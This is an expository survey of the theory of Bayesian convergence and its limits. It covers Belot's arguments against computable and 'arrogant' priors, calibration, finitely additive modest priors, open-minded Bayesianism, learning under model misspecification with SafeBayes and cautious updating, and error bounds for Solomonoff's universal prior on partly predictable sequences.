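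Solomonoff's universal prior escapes the argument only because it is uncomputable. Neth is interested in what happens to people who use computable approximations to it. Two such priors can each give positive probability to a world to which the other gives zero, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer guarantees that they will come to agree. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if some event has positive probability under one prior and zero under another, the first prior gives positive probability to *polarisation*, in which shared evidence drives the largest disagreement between them toward 1, the maximum possible.

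Suppose one person believes that an infinite sequence of bits comes from fair coin flips, while another gives 50% probability to fair coin flips and 50% to every bit being 0. If every bit is in fact 0, the second person's probability for that exceeds 0.999999 after 20 bits, while the first person's stays at zero.

In a more recent paper, *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot shows that computable Bayesians who aim only to predict the next bit correctly can learn any class of patterns that some computable method can learn. Any rule for forecasting the next bit defines a prior, so a Bayesian can give probability 0.6 to that method's guess at each step. It then assigns the correct bit a probability above 1/2 whenever the method guesses correctly. However, the probability of n correct guesses in a row is 0.6ⁿ, so the true world still has prior probability zero, and the Bayesian's confidence in the next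 bit never rises above 0.6.

Belot proves that powerful computable Bayesians cannot always become highly confident of their predictions, and cannot always use priors that include all the relevant background knowledge. Without limits on computation, neither problem arises for a countable class of sequences, because a Bayesian can give each sequence some positive weight. A computable Bayesian cannot do this for the class of all computable sequences because, by the diagonal argument, no program can list programs for all of them without also listing some that never produce an answer.

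### Calibration

The same construction applies to a more modest standard of success, *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it snows on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of snow, and so on for other forecasts. Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that Bayesian forecasters must give probability one to their own calibration in the long run. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no prior is calibrated on every possible sequence of data, and Dawid pointed out the connection with Putnam's argument the same year.

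In the alternating sequence, for example, the even prior's forecasts of a 1 approach 1/2, and half of the bits are 1s, so the average error approaches 0. But the bit is 0 whenever the forecast is exactly 1/2, and 1 whenever the forecast is below 1/2. Belot's test of "high-low calibration" detects this by averaging the errors separately for forecasts of at least 1/2 and forecasts below it. Here the average error is 1/2 in the high group and approaches −1/2 in the low group.

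Dawid's theorem applies to this prior too, so the prior assigns probability one to passing the high-low test. The prior fails the test on the alternating sequence, which is consistent with the theorem because that sequence has prior probability zero.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

In "Bayesian Orgulity" ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot argues that these theorems are an embarrassment for Bayesianism as an account of rationality. He complains that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed even when a problem is so hard that failure is typical.

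Belot's main example is the question of whether a sequence belongs to a countable set R, such as the set of sequences that are eventually constant. Finite data cannot settle this, because every finite string has some continuations in R and others outside it. A prior succeeds on a sequence in R if its probability for R eventually stays at or above 1/2, and on a sequence outside R if that probability eventually stays below 1/2. Every prior gives probability one to its own success. Yet Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, including some that begin with any given finite string.

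The result is worse for priors that he calls open-minded, meaning that no finite amount of data can fix their verdict for good. One such prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and divides the other half among the members of R, with 90% of that half on the first, 9% on the second and so on. An adversary who chooses the bits can make the probability of R keep rising and falling forever. To raise it, the adversary follows a member of R that the data still allow. That member's weight stays the same while the fair coin's weight halves with each bit. To lower it, the adversary picks bits that contradict the most probable remaining member of R. Each such bit divides R's weight by at least nine and the fair coin's by two, so four of them can bring the probability of R down from 99% to below 20%.

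The adversary's strategy also explains what Belot means by "typical". Suppose two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a sequence. A set of sequences is *comeagre*, or topologically large, if the second player can force the result into it whatever the first player does. The second player can force an open-minded prior to change its verdict on every turn, so the sequences that defeat the prior form a comeagre set. A similar strategy shows that every Bayesian forecaster fails the high-low calibration test on a comeagre set.

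Belot concedes that non-Bayesian methods for this problem fail on just as many sequences. He objects that Bayesians cannot admit that their own method might fail. A person might adopt a prior as the best available and still think it could fail on the true sequence, but every countably additive prior assigns that failure probability zero.

He also rejects two ways out. One treats the exceptions as far-fetched sceptical scenarios, like the possibility that life is a dream. But in this problem the data eventually refute every false sequence, so evidence does bear on the exceptions. The other forbids open-minded priors. Against this, Belot imagines observing Saturn's moon Hyperion to learn whether its motion is periodic or chaotic. A chaotic system can imitate a periodic one for long stretches, and a periodic one can be very complicated, so it would be odd if rationality required some finite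 run of data to settle the question permanently.

Huttegger replies that convergence is a minimal requirement for learning from experience, not a sign of immodesty. The theorems concern statements about the observations themselves, and in the limit, every observation has been made. He also questions Belot's notion of open-mindedness and use of topology.

Topological size is a doubtful guide to how worried a forecaster should be. Gong and colleagues report that the sequences in which the running fraction of 1s keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1 form a comeagre set. The sequences in which that fraction settles down are topologically negligible, although tosses of any ordinary coin produce such a sequence with probability one. Belot acknowledges that topological and probabilistic measures of size often conflict. His results show that nothing outside a prior supports its confidence,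 but not that failure is likely.

### Can a Bayesian be modest?

Adam Elga answered Belot in 2016 by giving up countable additivity. Doob's theorem needs this assumption, but some founders of Bayesian theory, including Bruno de Finetti, did not require it. Without it, countably many incompatible events can each have probability zero even though one of them is certain to occur. Elga described a prior without countable additivity that assigns probability one to the event that it will fail to converge to the truth about whether the long-run fraction of 1s is 0.9. Coherence alone therefore doesn't force a Bayesian to be certain of converging to the truth.

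Nielsen and Stewart built on this in 2019. They called a prior "reasonably modest" if it gives positive probability to failure whenever the set of failures is topologically typical. One of their constructions mixes an ordinary countably additive prior with a finitely additive one that gives probability one to every comeagre set.

Gong and colleagues object that such a prior is only nominally modest. Let P₁ have weight 0.7 and P₂ weight 0.3, and let P₁ assign probability one to the fraction of 1s converging. Let H be the hypothesis that the fraction keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. Since H describes a comeagre set, P₂ assigns it probability one, and the mixture initially assigns it probability 0.3.

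However, P₂ gives every finite string a probability of either 0 or 1, so it predicts a single infinite sequence. On any other sequence, the data eventually contradict that prediction and P₂ loses all its weight. The probability of H then stays at zero, whether or not H is true. An agent with this prior becomes certain even though it initially assigns a 30% chance to becoming certain of a falsehood. Gong and colleagues call such failures *deceptive*, because certainty of a falsehood feels the same as certainty of a truth and leads to the same decisions. The mixture in the all-zero example fails less severely, because its probability for the true pattern never comes close to 0 or 1.

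Nielsen and Stewart also construct a prior that gives every finite string the same probability as P₁ does but gives probability one to every comeagre set. It gives H probability one from the beginning, and no data can change that. Gong and colleagues say they don't know whether all priors of this type have deceptive failures with positive probability. Their argument is strongest against the claim that admitting a chance of failure is enough for modesty, since an agent can admit the chance and never act on it. Gong and colleagues do not offer a countably additive prior that avoids Belot's original charge.

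### Adding hypotheses along the way

A more practical response to an incomplete prior is to add new hypotheses when someone thinks of them. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea in 2016 as *open-minded Bayesianism*, which is unrelated to Belot's open-minded priors. Their agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a "catch-all" that stands for all the hypotheses nobody has proposed yet.

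*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* examines several versions. In the "silent" version, the agent ignores the catch-all and calculates every probability on the assumption that the truth is on the current list. The agent can give a new hypothesis any posterior weight p, and multiplies the older weights by 1 − p. In the "hybrid" version, the agent takes a new hypothesis's prior weight from the catch-all's limited reserve, then calculates its posterior weight as if it had been on the list from the beginning.

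Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether the agent's forecasts converge to the truth after the true hypothesis is added to the list. The forecasts converge if the list eventually stops growing, because the agent is then an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth. Convergence can fail if new hypotheses are added indefinitely.

The silent version fails easily. Suppose each bit is a 1 with probability 0.9, and the agent's list already includes this hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes a new hypothesis that gives probability 1 to the next bit being a 0, and the agent assigns it a posterior weight of 0.3. Even if the true hypothesis holds all the remaining weight, the agent's probability that the next bit is a 0 is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and it returns to that level each time a new hypothesis arrives.

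Calculating the weights of such newcomers from past data often fails to limit them, because hypotheses that people devise after seeing the data usually fit it too well. In the same example, the true hypothesis gives a typical string of ten bits a probability of about 0.039, while a hypothesis tailored to those bits can give them probability 1. A prior weight of 1/200 is then enough to give the newcomer a posterior weight above 1/10. After 50 bits, a prior weight of about one in a hundred million is enough.

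The hybrid version fails even though its reserve is limited. Suppose the true world is a fair coin and the ith newcomer receives a fraction 1/2ⁱ of the reserve, so that the reserve never runs out. The older hypotheses lose about half their probability with each bit, while the newcomer fits all the bits so far perfectly. If the reserve starts at 1/2, the ith newcomer will hold more than two thirds of the weight if it arrives just over i + 2 bits after the previous one. If it then forecasts a 1 with probability 0.9, the agent's forecast is at least 0.76, when the correct value is 0.5. This can happen infinitely often on every sequence.

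The failure is surprising, because the true hypothesis keeps a positive share of the prior throughout. A single mixture of all the hypotheses that ever join the list would hold a grain of truth, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem its forecasts would merge with the truth with probability one. But the list was tailored to one particular sequence, and a fair coin gives every particular sequence probability zero, so the theorem allows the mixture to fail on that sequence.

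Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a guarantee with a *forward-looking* version. It keeps the limited reserve but treats each new hypothesis as if it had given the past data the same probability as the agent did, so those data don't count for or against it. In the betting market, the new hypothesis is like a bettor who accepted the market price until they formed an opinion, so their wealth did not change before then. This bettor draws starting wealth from the reserve and can take money from the bettor who holds the true hypothesis only by making better forecasts from then on.

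If the true hypothesis is added with 1% of the total wealth, the agent's log loss from then on can exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many other hypotheses are added. The agent's forecasts of the next bit therefore converge to the true chances with probability one. The rules for generating and weighting new hypotheses may depend on the data, but the theorem assumes that both rules are fixed in advance. The probability-zero set of cases in which the forecasts fail to converge may differ from one rule to another.

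The drawback is that a new theory receives no credit for past data, even if it explains all of it. Some philosophers would object that old evidence can support a new theory. Others would welcome the restriction, since counting the data that inspired a hypothesis as further evidence for it uses the data twice. The guarantee also holds only once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, and the method does not specify where new hypotheses come from.

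## Theory and simulation of Bayesian updating when the truth is left out

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses *misspecified* if it leaves out the true one. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that, for independent data and under certain conditions, the posterior weight then gathers on the hypotheses closest to the truth.

### Berk's theorem

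"Closest" here refers to *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the true law gives outcome y probability p(y) and a hypothesis gives it q(y), the divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. This is the expected log loss of the hypothesis minus the expected log loss of the truth, so it measures the average cost per observation of forecasting with q instead of p. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise.

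The earlier coin gives a 1 with probability 0.7, while hypothesis A puts that probability at 0.9 and hypothesis B puts it at 0.5. Both are off by 0.2, but A's divergence is 0.154 and B's is only 0.082, because the loss under A is large whenever a 0 occurs. The posterior therefore concentrates on B.

The law of large numbers explains why. The logarithm of the odds between two hypotheses is a sum with one term per observation, and the average term approaches the difference between their divergences. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) uses this to approximate the posterior weight of hypothesis 1 against hypothesis 2 after t observations as

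1/(1 + r·exp(−t(D₂ − D₁))),

where D₁ and D₂ are the divergences and r is the prior odds of hypothesis 2 to hypothesis 1. With equal priors, this gives B a weight of about 0.999 after 100 bits. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out, the agent becomes certain of the closer hypothesis even though it is false. Economists use the theorem to model people with mistaken views of the world. In *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), for example, someone with a stalled career tries to learn about her own ability and her circumstances.

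Bayesian updating can approach certainty slowly when two hypotheses are nearly equally close to the truth. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* considers a coin with a 0.65 chance of success and hypotheses of 0.75 and 0.5. The first is closer, but only by 0.021 per toss. By the binomial formula, the worse hypothesis fits the data better a little over a third of the time after 100 tosses, and about a tenth of the time after 1,000.

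### A fair coin and two biased hypotheses

Berk also showed that when several hypotheses are equally close, the posterior need not settle down at all. A fair coin is enough to see this. Hypothesis L gives heads probability 1/3 and hypothesis H gives heads probability 2/3. Each has a divergence of 0.059 from the truth, and they start with equal weights. Every head doubles the odds of H to L and every tail halves them, so

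odds of H to L = 2^(heads − tails).

The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal probability. With probability one, it visits every whole number, positive and negative, infinitely often. The forecast swings with it:

| Lead of heads over tails | Weight of H | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 0.008 | 0.336 |
| −3 | 0.111 | 0.370 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
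| 3 | 0.889 | 0.630 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.664 |

The typical lead grows like the square root of the number of tosses, so the mixture is near the extremes more and more of the time. The chance that one hypothesis holds over 99% of the weight is about 48% after 100 tosses and 94% after 10,000.

Yet the equal mixture of L and H gives the correct forecast, ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 2/3 = ½. The Bayesian starts with those weights, but the first toss changes them. After 10,000 tosses, its total log loss exceeds that of the fair coin by about 560 on average, only slightly less than the excess of 589 for L or H alone.

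Yang and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident*, find that when the candidate models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian selection tends to support one with high confidence and reject the others. They connect this behaviour to a problem in biology, where Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees from molecular data often give a tree an implausibly high probability.

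### Regression on data with uneven noise

Berk's theorem might suggest that a Bayesian will do about as well as the best available hypothesis, at least if there is no tie for best. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested this in simulations of linear regression, which models a number Y as a weighted sum of other measurements (the covariates) plus random noise. The standard version assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false in their data.

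In the simplest design, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, X is a random number between −1 and 1 and Y is noise around zero, while on tails X and Y are exactly zero. The hypotheses are polynomials in X of degree 0 to 50, each with constant noise. The best of them is the flat line Y = 0. It belongs to the simplest model, to which the prior gives substantial weight. About half the points lie exactly on that line, which should make the problem easier.

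After 100 points, the Bayesian forecast instead follows a curve that bends to fit the noise, and its squared error is far above that of the flat line. As data accumulate, the posterior moves to polynomials of higher and higher degree. The points at zero cause this failure, even though they make up half the data and lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen remove them, leaving only data that fit the model's assumptions, Bayesian regression does very well.

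The main experiments use up to 50 or up to 100 independent covariates, of which only the first four matter:

Y = 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) + noise.

In the correctly specified experiment, the noise always has variance 1/40. In the misspecified experiment, half the points have all covariates and Y equal to zero, and the noise in the others has variance 1/20. The best model's average squared error is therefore 1/40 in both. The longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), averages results over repeated runs, including 30 runs of the misspecified experiment with 50 covariates. It compares methods by their squared error, whether they select the model with four covariates, and whether they correctly estimate the size of their own errors.

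Bayesian regression passes all three when its assumptions hold, and adding useless covariates to go from 50 to 100 makes almost no difference. When the noise assumption is false, it fails all three. It recovers at very large sample sizes, but it needs much more data to reach a given accuracy with 100 covariates than with 50.

Theorems of Berk's type give little information about this delay. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the concentration result to infinite-dimensional sets of hypotheses, under conditions on the size of the set and on the prior weight near the closest points. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the strongest such theorems need much stricter conditions than the corresponding theorems for sets that contain the truth, and show that their regression problem violates the conditions of one such theorem.

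The growing delay suggests that Bayesian regression would fail forever with infinitely many covariates, but the simulations cannot prove this because they can only include finitely many. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that Bayesian updating fails forever in a related but more artificial classification problem.

### How poor models can make a good mixture

Grünwald and van Ommen cite a version of the earlier bound on a mixture's excess log loss, essentially due to Andrew Barron. In their problem, the mixture's average excess loss per observation, relative to the best hypothesis, shrinks like (ln n)/n. At first, this seems incompatible with a posterior concentrated on bad models.

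This happens because an average of bad models can be closer to the truth than any single model in the set. In the two-bias coin example, L and H each have a divergence of 0.059, while their equal mixture has a divergence of zero. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" when some mixture is closer to the truth than every single hypothesis, and "benign" otherwise. They call it *hypercompression* when the Bayesian mixture has a lower total log loss on the data than the best single hypothesis. In their experiments, the mixture's loss is clearly lower at sample sizes below 100.

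In the regression problem, the mixture gains its advantage at the easy points. At X = 0, a polynomial's prediction depends only on its constant term, so the many curves in the posterior nearly agree there. These curves also have a lower noise variance than the best model, because they fit some of the noise. Halving the assumed variance reduces log loss by 0.347 whenever Y exactly equals the predicted value, as it can at every easy point. Away from zero, the curves disagree, which widens the mixture's forecast and limits its losses on the noisy points. The mixture therefore behaves like a model whose noise varies with X, although the noise is constant in every model it contains.

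For any single model in the set, the expected log loss is

(expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²),

where σ² is its assumed noise variance. At a given σ², a lower log loss therefore means a lower squared error. The formula doesn't apply to a mixture, which can have an excellent log loss and still predict the average value of Y badly.

The hand-worked mixture of P and H fails in a similar way. H's success on the odd bits made up for its guesses on the even ones, just as good forecasts at the easy points in the regression problem make up for a bad curve elsewhere. But the mixture of P and H never did better in total than its best member. H gained weight because its own record was good, whereas the regression models did well together because their forecasts were averaged. Checking each hypothesis's total loss would explain H's influence, but in the regression problem it would show only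 that the flat line should have gained the most weight.

### Lowering the learning rate

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen recommend is to make Bayes' rule respond less to each observation. It raises the probability of the data to a power η, the *learning rate*:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight × (probability of the data)^η.

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. At η = 0.4, an observation that would double the odds under Bayes' rule multiplies them by only 1.32.

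To see why this can help, let q* be the hypothesis closest to the truth p, and replace every hypothesis q by p × (q/q*)^η. If each new function sums to at most 1 over all outcomes, these functions can serve as probability laws, with any missing probability assigned to an outcome that never occurs. Bayes' rule then gives the new laws the same weights that the slower rule gives the old hypotheses, because the factors common to all the new laws cancel. The law that replaces q* is p itself, so the truth is now in the set and the ordinary convergence theorems apply. Learning takes longer, however, roughly in proportion to 1/η.

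The argument works for a given η if the average of (q/q*)^η under the true law is at most 1 for every q. For the coin with probability 0.7 and hypotheses A and B, this holds up to η ≈ 0.147. Bayes' rule, which has η = 1, still converges to B, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the fair coin with L and H, the average is (2^η + 2^−η)/2, which is above 1 for every positive η. A lower learning rate doesn't break the tie, because the odds become 2^(η(heads − tails)), which still swing endlessly, but more slowly.

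The best η depends on the unknown truth, so one has to estimate η. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order with each candidate rate; the 2014 experiments use 25 rates between 1 and 1/256. Before each new observation, it computes the expected log loss of a hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights. It then picks the rate with the lowest total loss.

Scoring a randomly drawn hypothesis removes the advantage of averaging. For the fair coin with equal weights on L and H, the mixture's log loss is 0.693 per toss, but the expected loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis is 0.752. The usual Bayesian method scores the mixture, so it tends to choose rates near 1, where hypercompression hides the problem.

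In the polynomial example, SafeBayes selects a learning rate of about 0.4 and predicts well. In the main experiments, it does slightly worse than Bayesian regression when the assumptions hold and far better when they don't. It needs about twice as many data points to reach the same accuracy in the misspecified version, as expected when half of them carry almost no information.

SafeBayes works well in simulations that the proofs do not cover. Grünwald's 2012 theorem for SafeBayes assumes that no observation can favour one hypothesis over another by more than a fixed factor, and it applies to the average of all the posteriors so far. In the experiments, the noise is normal, so this factor can be arbitrarily large, and the current posterior works well without averaging.

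The range of cases is still narrow. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the design as "evilly chosen". When they moved the easy points or added a little noise to them, the problem persisted but was smaller. The 2017 paper cites work by de Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes on several real data sets, so the effect isn't confined to artificial examples. But every simulated point is independent of the others, so the simulations don't test patterns that depend on position, such as "every even bit is 1". Grünwald and van Ommen also say in their supplement that SafeBayes can't solve some problems of misspecification.

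### Reacting less and less to new data

A Bayesian with a constant learning rate still ends up with a single closest hypothesis if there is one. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, which they revised in October 2025, study an agent that can settle on a mixture instead. The agent moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

new weight = (1 − γ) × old weight + γ × weight after Bayes' rule.

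The fraction γ shrinks as observations accumulate, for example as 1/n. It must shrink faster than 1/ln n so that random fluctuations vanish, but slowly enough that the fractions sum to infinity, so that the agent never stops learning.

Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses and outcomes, every hypothesis gives every outcome positive probability, and the data are independent. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts converge, with probability one, to the mixture of hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. If some mixture equals the true law, the forecasts converge to that law. In one of their examples, an agent wrongly assumes that people's diet and sleep are independent causes of their health. Any correlated distribution is a mixture of independent ones, so with enough hypotheses the agent learns to predict correctly, while a Bayesian does not.

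In the two-bias coin example, suppose H has weight 0.8. Bayes' rule raises the weight to 0.889 after a head and lowers it to 0.667 after a tail. The average of the two is 0.778, so the weight drifts slightly toward one half on average, but the change after any single toss is much larger than this drift. If γ is 0.01, each toss moves the weight only 1% of the way to the Bayesian posterior. Over many tosses, the upward and downward changes largely cancel and the drift accumulates. The proof shows that the average movement improves the mixture's expected log loss except at a resting point. The hardest step is to rule out convergence to a resting point that gives no weight to a hypothesis the best mixture includes.

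In the betting market, the rule corresponds to every bettor staking only a fraction γ of the Kelly amount. L and H then take turns winning small sums, and neither ever comes close to holding all the money.

If γ stays constant, the weights keep fluctuating. Bervoets and colleagues show that the weights are close to the best mixture almost all the time if γ is small enough. If γ is above 1, the agent overreacts and its weights may swing wildly.

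Better forecasts do not always mean better beliefs about which hypothesis is true. In another of their examples, a signal occurs with probability 2/3 in the true state and 1/3 in the other. If the agent thinks these probabilities are 1/10 and 9/10, a Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the cautious agent ends up assigning probability 7/24 to the right one. If the agent thinks they are 9/10 and 1/10, the Bayesian becomes certain of the right state, while the cautious agent ends up assigning it only 17/24.

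Cautious updating also slows learning when the truth is in the set. Suppose H is true, and the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. After 100 tosses, Bayes' rule typically makes the odds against L billions to one. With γ = 1/n, a calculation that follows only the average movement still gives L roughly 15% of the weight after a million tosses. The theorem guarantees that this share eventually vanishes, but gives no useful bound on how long that takes.

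The closest mixture may also predict a sub-pattern poorly. The theorem does not cover the all-zero sequence with the even rule and the odd rule, because their forecasts depend on position, but the same updating can still be applied. As γ shrinks, the two weights settle at 1/2, and the forecast probability of a 0 settles at 3/4 on every bit. That matches the Bayesian mixture on the odd bits and is slightly better on the even ones. No other fixed pair of weights has a lower total log loss, because adding weight to the even rule improves the forecasts on even bits but worsens them on odd bits, where that rule gives a 0 probability 1/2.

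## Error bounds for the universal prior on partly predictable sequences

Slower updating cannot fix the mixture of the even rule and the odd rule, because no average of the two is certain of a 0 on every bit. The other option is a richer set of hypotheses. Solomonoff's universal prior has one of the richest sets that a program can list. The LessWrong counterexamples left open whether it learns that every even bit is 1 when the odd bits are unpredictable. It does, after a correction for the probability it loses along the way, but the known bounds allow it to learn very slowly.

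### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose a universal computer takes fair coin flips as its program and prints bits one at a time, with no way to erase them. The universal prior, M, gives a string x the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so

M(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where each program ends at the last bit that the computer reads before it has printed x. If a 20-bit program prints an infinite sequence, M gives that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

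M is also a mixture prior. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes it as a weighted average of hypotheses ν with weights 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of ν, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

Some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing another bit. They count toward M(x) but not toward M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x) is larger than M(x0) + M(x1). A *semimeasure* is a prior that may lose probability in this way as a string grows. Suppose M(x) = 0.0100, M(x1) = 0.0040 and M(x0) = 0.0001. The forecast of a 1 is M(x1)/M(x) = 0.40, even though a 1 is 40 times as probable as a 0. *Normalisation* divides M(x1) by M(x0) + M(x1) instead of M(x), which raises the forecast to 0.976.

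Solomonoff's guarantee for computable worlds follows from the bounds at the start of this account. If a k-bit program prints the whole sequence, the probabilities that the universal prior M places on wrong bits sum to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, or about 69 plus the constant for a 100-bit program. If the sequence is random but a k-bit program computes the true probabilities, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's forecasts and those probabilities is at most half of k ln 2, plus a constant.

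The errors need not shrink steadily. Hutter notes that M's probability for the wrong bit at time t is never much below 2^−K(t). After a long run of 1s, for example, M still assigns some weight to a short program that prints 1s until the billionth bit and then prints a 0. M therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 at the billionth bit than at most of the bits around it.

### Why Putnam's argument does not apply

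Putnam's diagonal argument defeats every computable prior, but M is uncomputable. A computer can produce increasingly close lower bounds on M(x) by running more programs for longer, but it can't compute how close a bound is. Functions that can be approximated from below in this way are called *lower semicomputable*. As Sterkenburg explains, a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, but no program can list all the computable probability laws. A mixture of everything on the list is itself on the list, so M belongs to the class it dominates.

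M's forecasts are harder to compute than M itself, because each is a ratio of two quantities whose estimates keep rising. Sterkenburg shows that no program can approximate the forecasts from below. If one could, a second program could print 1s until it confirmed that M's forecast of another 1 was above 1/2, then print a 0, and repeat forever. M would then keep making large errors on a computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's guarantee.

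Anyone who uses M must therefore stop computing at some point and accept an estimate. If the rule for when to stop is computable, the result is a computable predictor, and every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that some such sequence is no more complex than the predictor, up to a constant, so a computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

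Sterkenburg asks what M gains over a simpler mixture of only the computable laws. If a predictor may be uncomputable, that mixture would also learn every computable world, and it would not lose probability. He also doubts that M justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, because M's reliability comes from dominance rather than from the extra weight on short programs. Versions of M that use different universal computers can disagree forever on some sequences.

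M gives an infinite sequence positive probability only if some program prints it. Fair coin flips almost never produce such a sequence, but the guarantee still covers them because M dominates the fair coin's law. The guarantee does not cover a fixed uncomputable sequence that no computable law generates, or a sequence whose even bits follow a simple rule and whose odd bits are arbitrary.

### Hutter's question about repeated bits

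Hutter asked what M does with a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which each even bit repeats the odd bit before it and the odd bits are uncomputable. A child would soon predict the even bits perfectly, but in 2009 nobody knew whether M would. Lattimore and colleagues point out that many classification problems have this form. For example, a computer might receive images of handwritten characters, each followed by its correct label. The label depends on the image in a fairly simple way, but the images may follow no simple law.

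Their positive theorem concerns any program f that, given any string of bits, eventually either predicts the next bit or declines to predict. If f predicts infinitely often and is always right, the normalised M's probability for the bit that f predicts converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

The proof examines the programs that break the pattern. Let x be the string so far, b the bit that f predicts next, and b′ the other bit. Because f is computable, a computer can monitor another program's output and halt that program as soon as it contradicts f. This turns every program whose output begins with xb′ into one that prints exactly xb′ and halts. Write m(y) for the probability that a random program prints exactly y and halts. Then M(xb′) is at most a constant times m(xb′). Changing the last bit of a string takes only a few extra instructions, so m(xb′) is within a constant factor of m(xb).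 Therefore

M's error = M(xb′)/(M(x0) + M(x1)) ≤ constant × m(xb)/M(xb).

The remaining step is to show that m/M goes to zero along every infinite sequence. Roughly, as n grows, the programs that stop right after printing the sequence's first n bits must become a negligible share of all programs that print those bits. Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Daniel Turetsky proved this in 2010 but did not publish the proof, and Lattimore and colleagues cite a private communication. Andreev and Kumok (2014), who study the sum of m/M along a sequence, report the result from a copy that Miller gave them.

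For each program, M also contains a version that halts at the first contradiction. The proof relies on this kind of closure, which Garrabrant had pointed to, so it does not cover his mixture with the uncomputable hypothesis G.

### Why normalisation matters here

Without normalisation, M can fail on Hutter's example. Lattimore and colleagues first construct a string z after which M loses almost all its probability. They choose a number n and build z one bit at a time. Whenever the rising estimate of M's probability for one possible next bit exceeds 2^−n, they append the other bit. Each step gives up at least 2^−n of probability, so the process must end, and M then gives each continuation of z at most 2^−n.

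However, M gives z itself a much higher probability. A short program that contains n can carry out the same construction, print z, and then search forever for a next step without finding one. Describing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits. For n = 30, M(z) is about 2⁻¹⁰, while its two continuations together have at most 2⁻²⁹. Apart from constant factors, the continuations therefore have at most about two millionths of the probability of z.

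Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence along which M loses almost all its probability infinitely often. They then write every bit twice, so a program that stalls after a bit of the original sequence becomes one that stalls just before that bit's repeat. M therefore loses at least a fixed share of its probability before infinitely many bits in even positions, and its probability for the correct bit cannot converge to 1. Normalisation removes the stalled programs from the forecast.

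In a computable world, M's total log loss is finite. Every loss of probability adds to that total, so these losses must shrink to zero whether or not one normalises M. When M gives the world probability zero, its total log loss is infinite and no longer bounds the losses of probability.

The size of the exception is uncertain. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, define M slightly more broadly and think that the failure occurs for some versions but not all. Leike and Hutter, in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion*, found that normalisation also makes a difference to belief in "all ravens are black". On any computable sequence of observations consistent with that statement, belief in it falls infinitely often without normalisation but only finitely often with it. Normalising also has little downside for a predictor,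 since a computer can only approximate the forecasts in the limit with or without it.

### How fast the errors shrink

Convergence alone does not limit how long learning takes. Bauwens and Kuznetsov supply bounds for the normalised M. Its error at a patterned position is the probability that it gives to the wrong bit. If a k-bit program can decide which strings obey the pattern, then for every power γ above 1,

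the sum of (error)^γ over the patterned positions ≤ constant × k^(2γ) × 2^(γk).

Because the sum is finite, the errors converge to zero, so this theorem also proves convergence without the unpublished result. For γ = 2, let S be the sum of the squared errors. The error can exceed 0.1 at most 100S times and one half at most 4S times, so a learner who always picks the more probable bit makes only finitely many mistakes on the pattern.

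However, the bound on S is enormous, at about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ times an unknown constant for a 20-bit program. When a 20-bit program prints the whole sequence, Solomonoff's bound on the plain sum of errors is about 14 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the bound on S has to grow exponentially in k.

The plain sum of errors can grow without limit, even for the pattern "every even bit is 0". For infinitely many lengths N, some string of N bits obeys this pattern and yet M's errors on its even bits add up to at least a constant times

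log N/(log log N)².

The expression grows very slowly: with logarithms to base 2, it is 1.8 for N = 2⁶⁴ and 10.2 for N = 2¹⁰²⁴. The strings may differ from one length to the next, but a theorem by Andreev and Kumok, adapted to this pattern, gives a single infinite sequence on which the total is infinite. For any fixed pattern, the total over the first N bits grows at most slightly faster than the square of log N.

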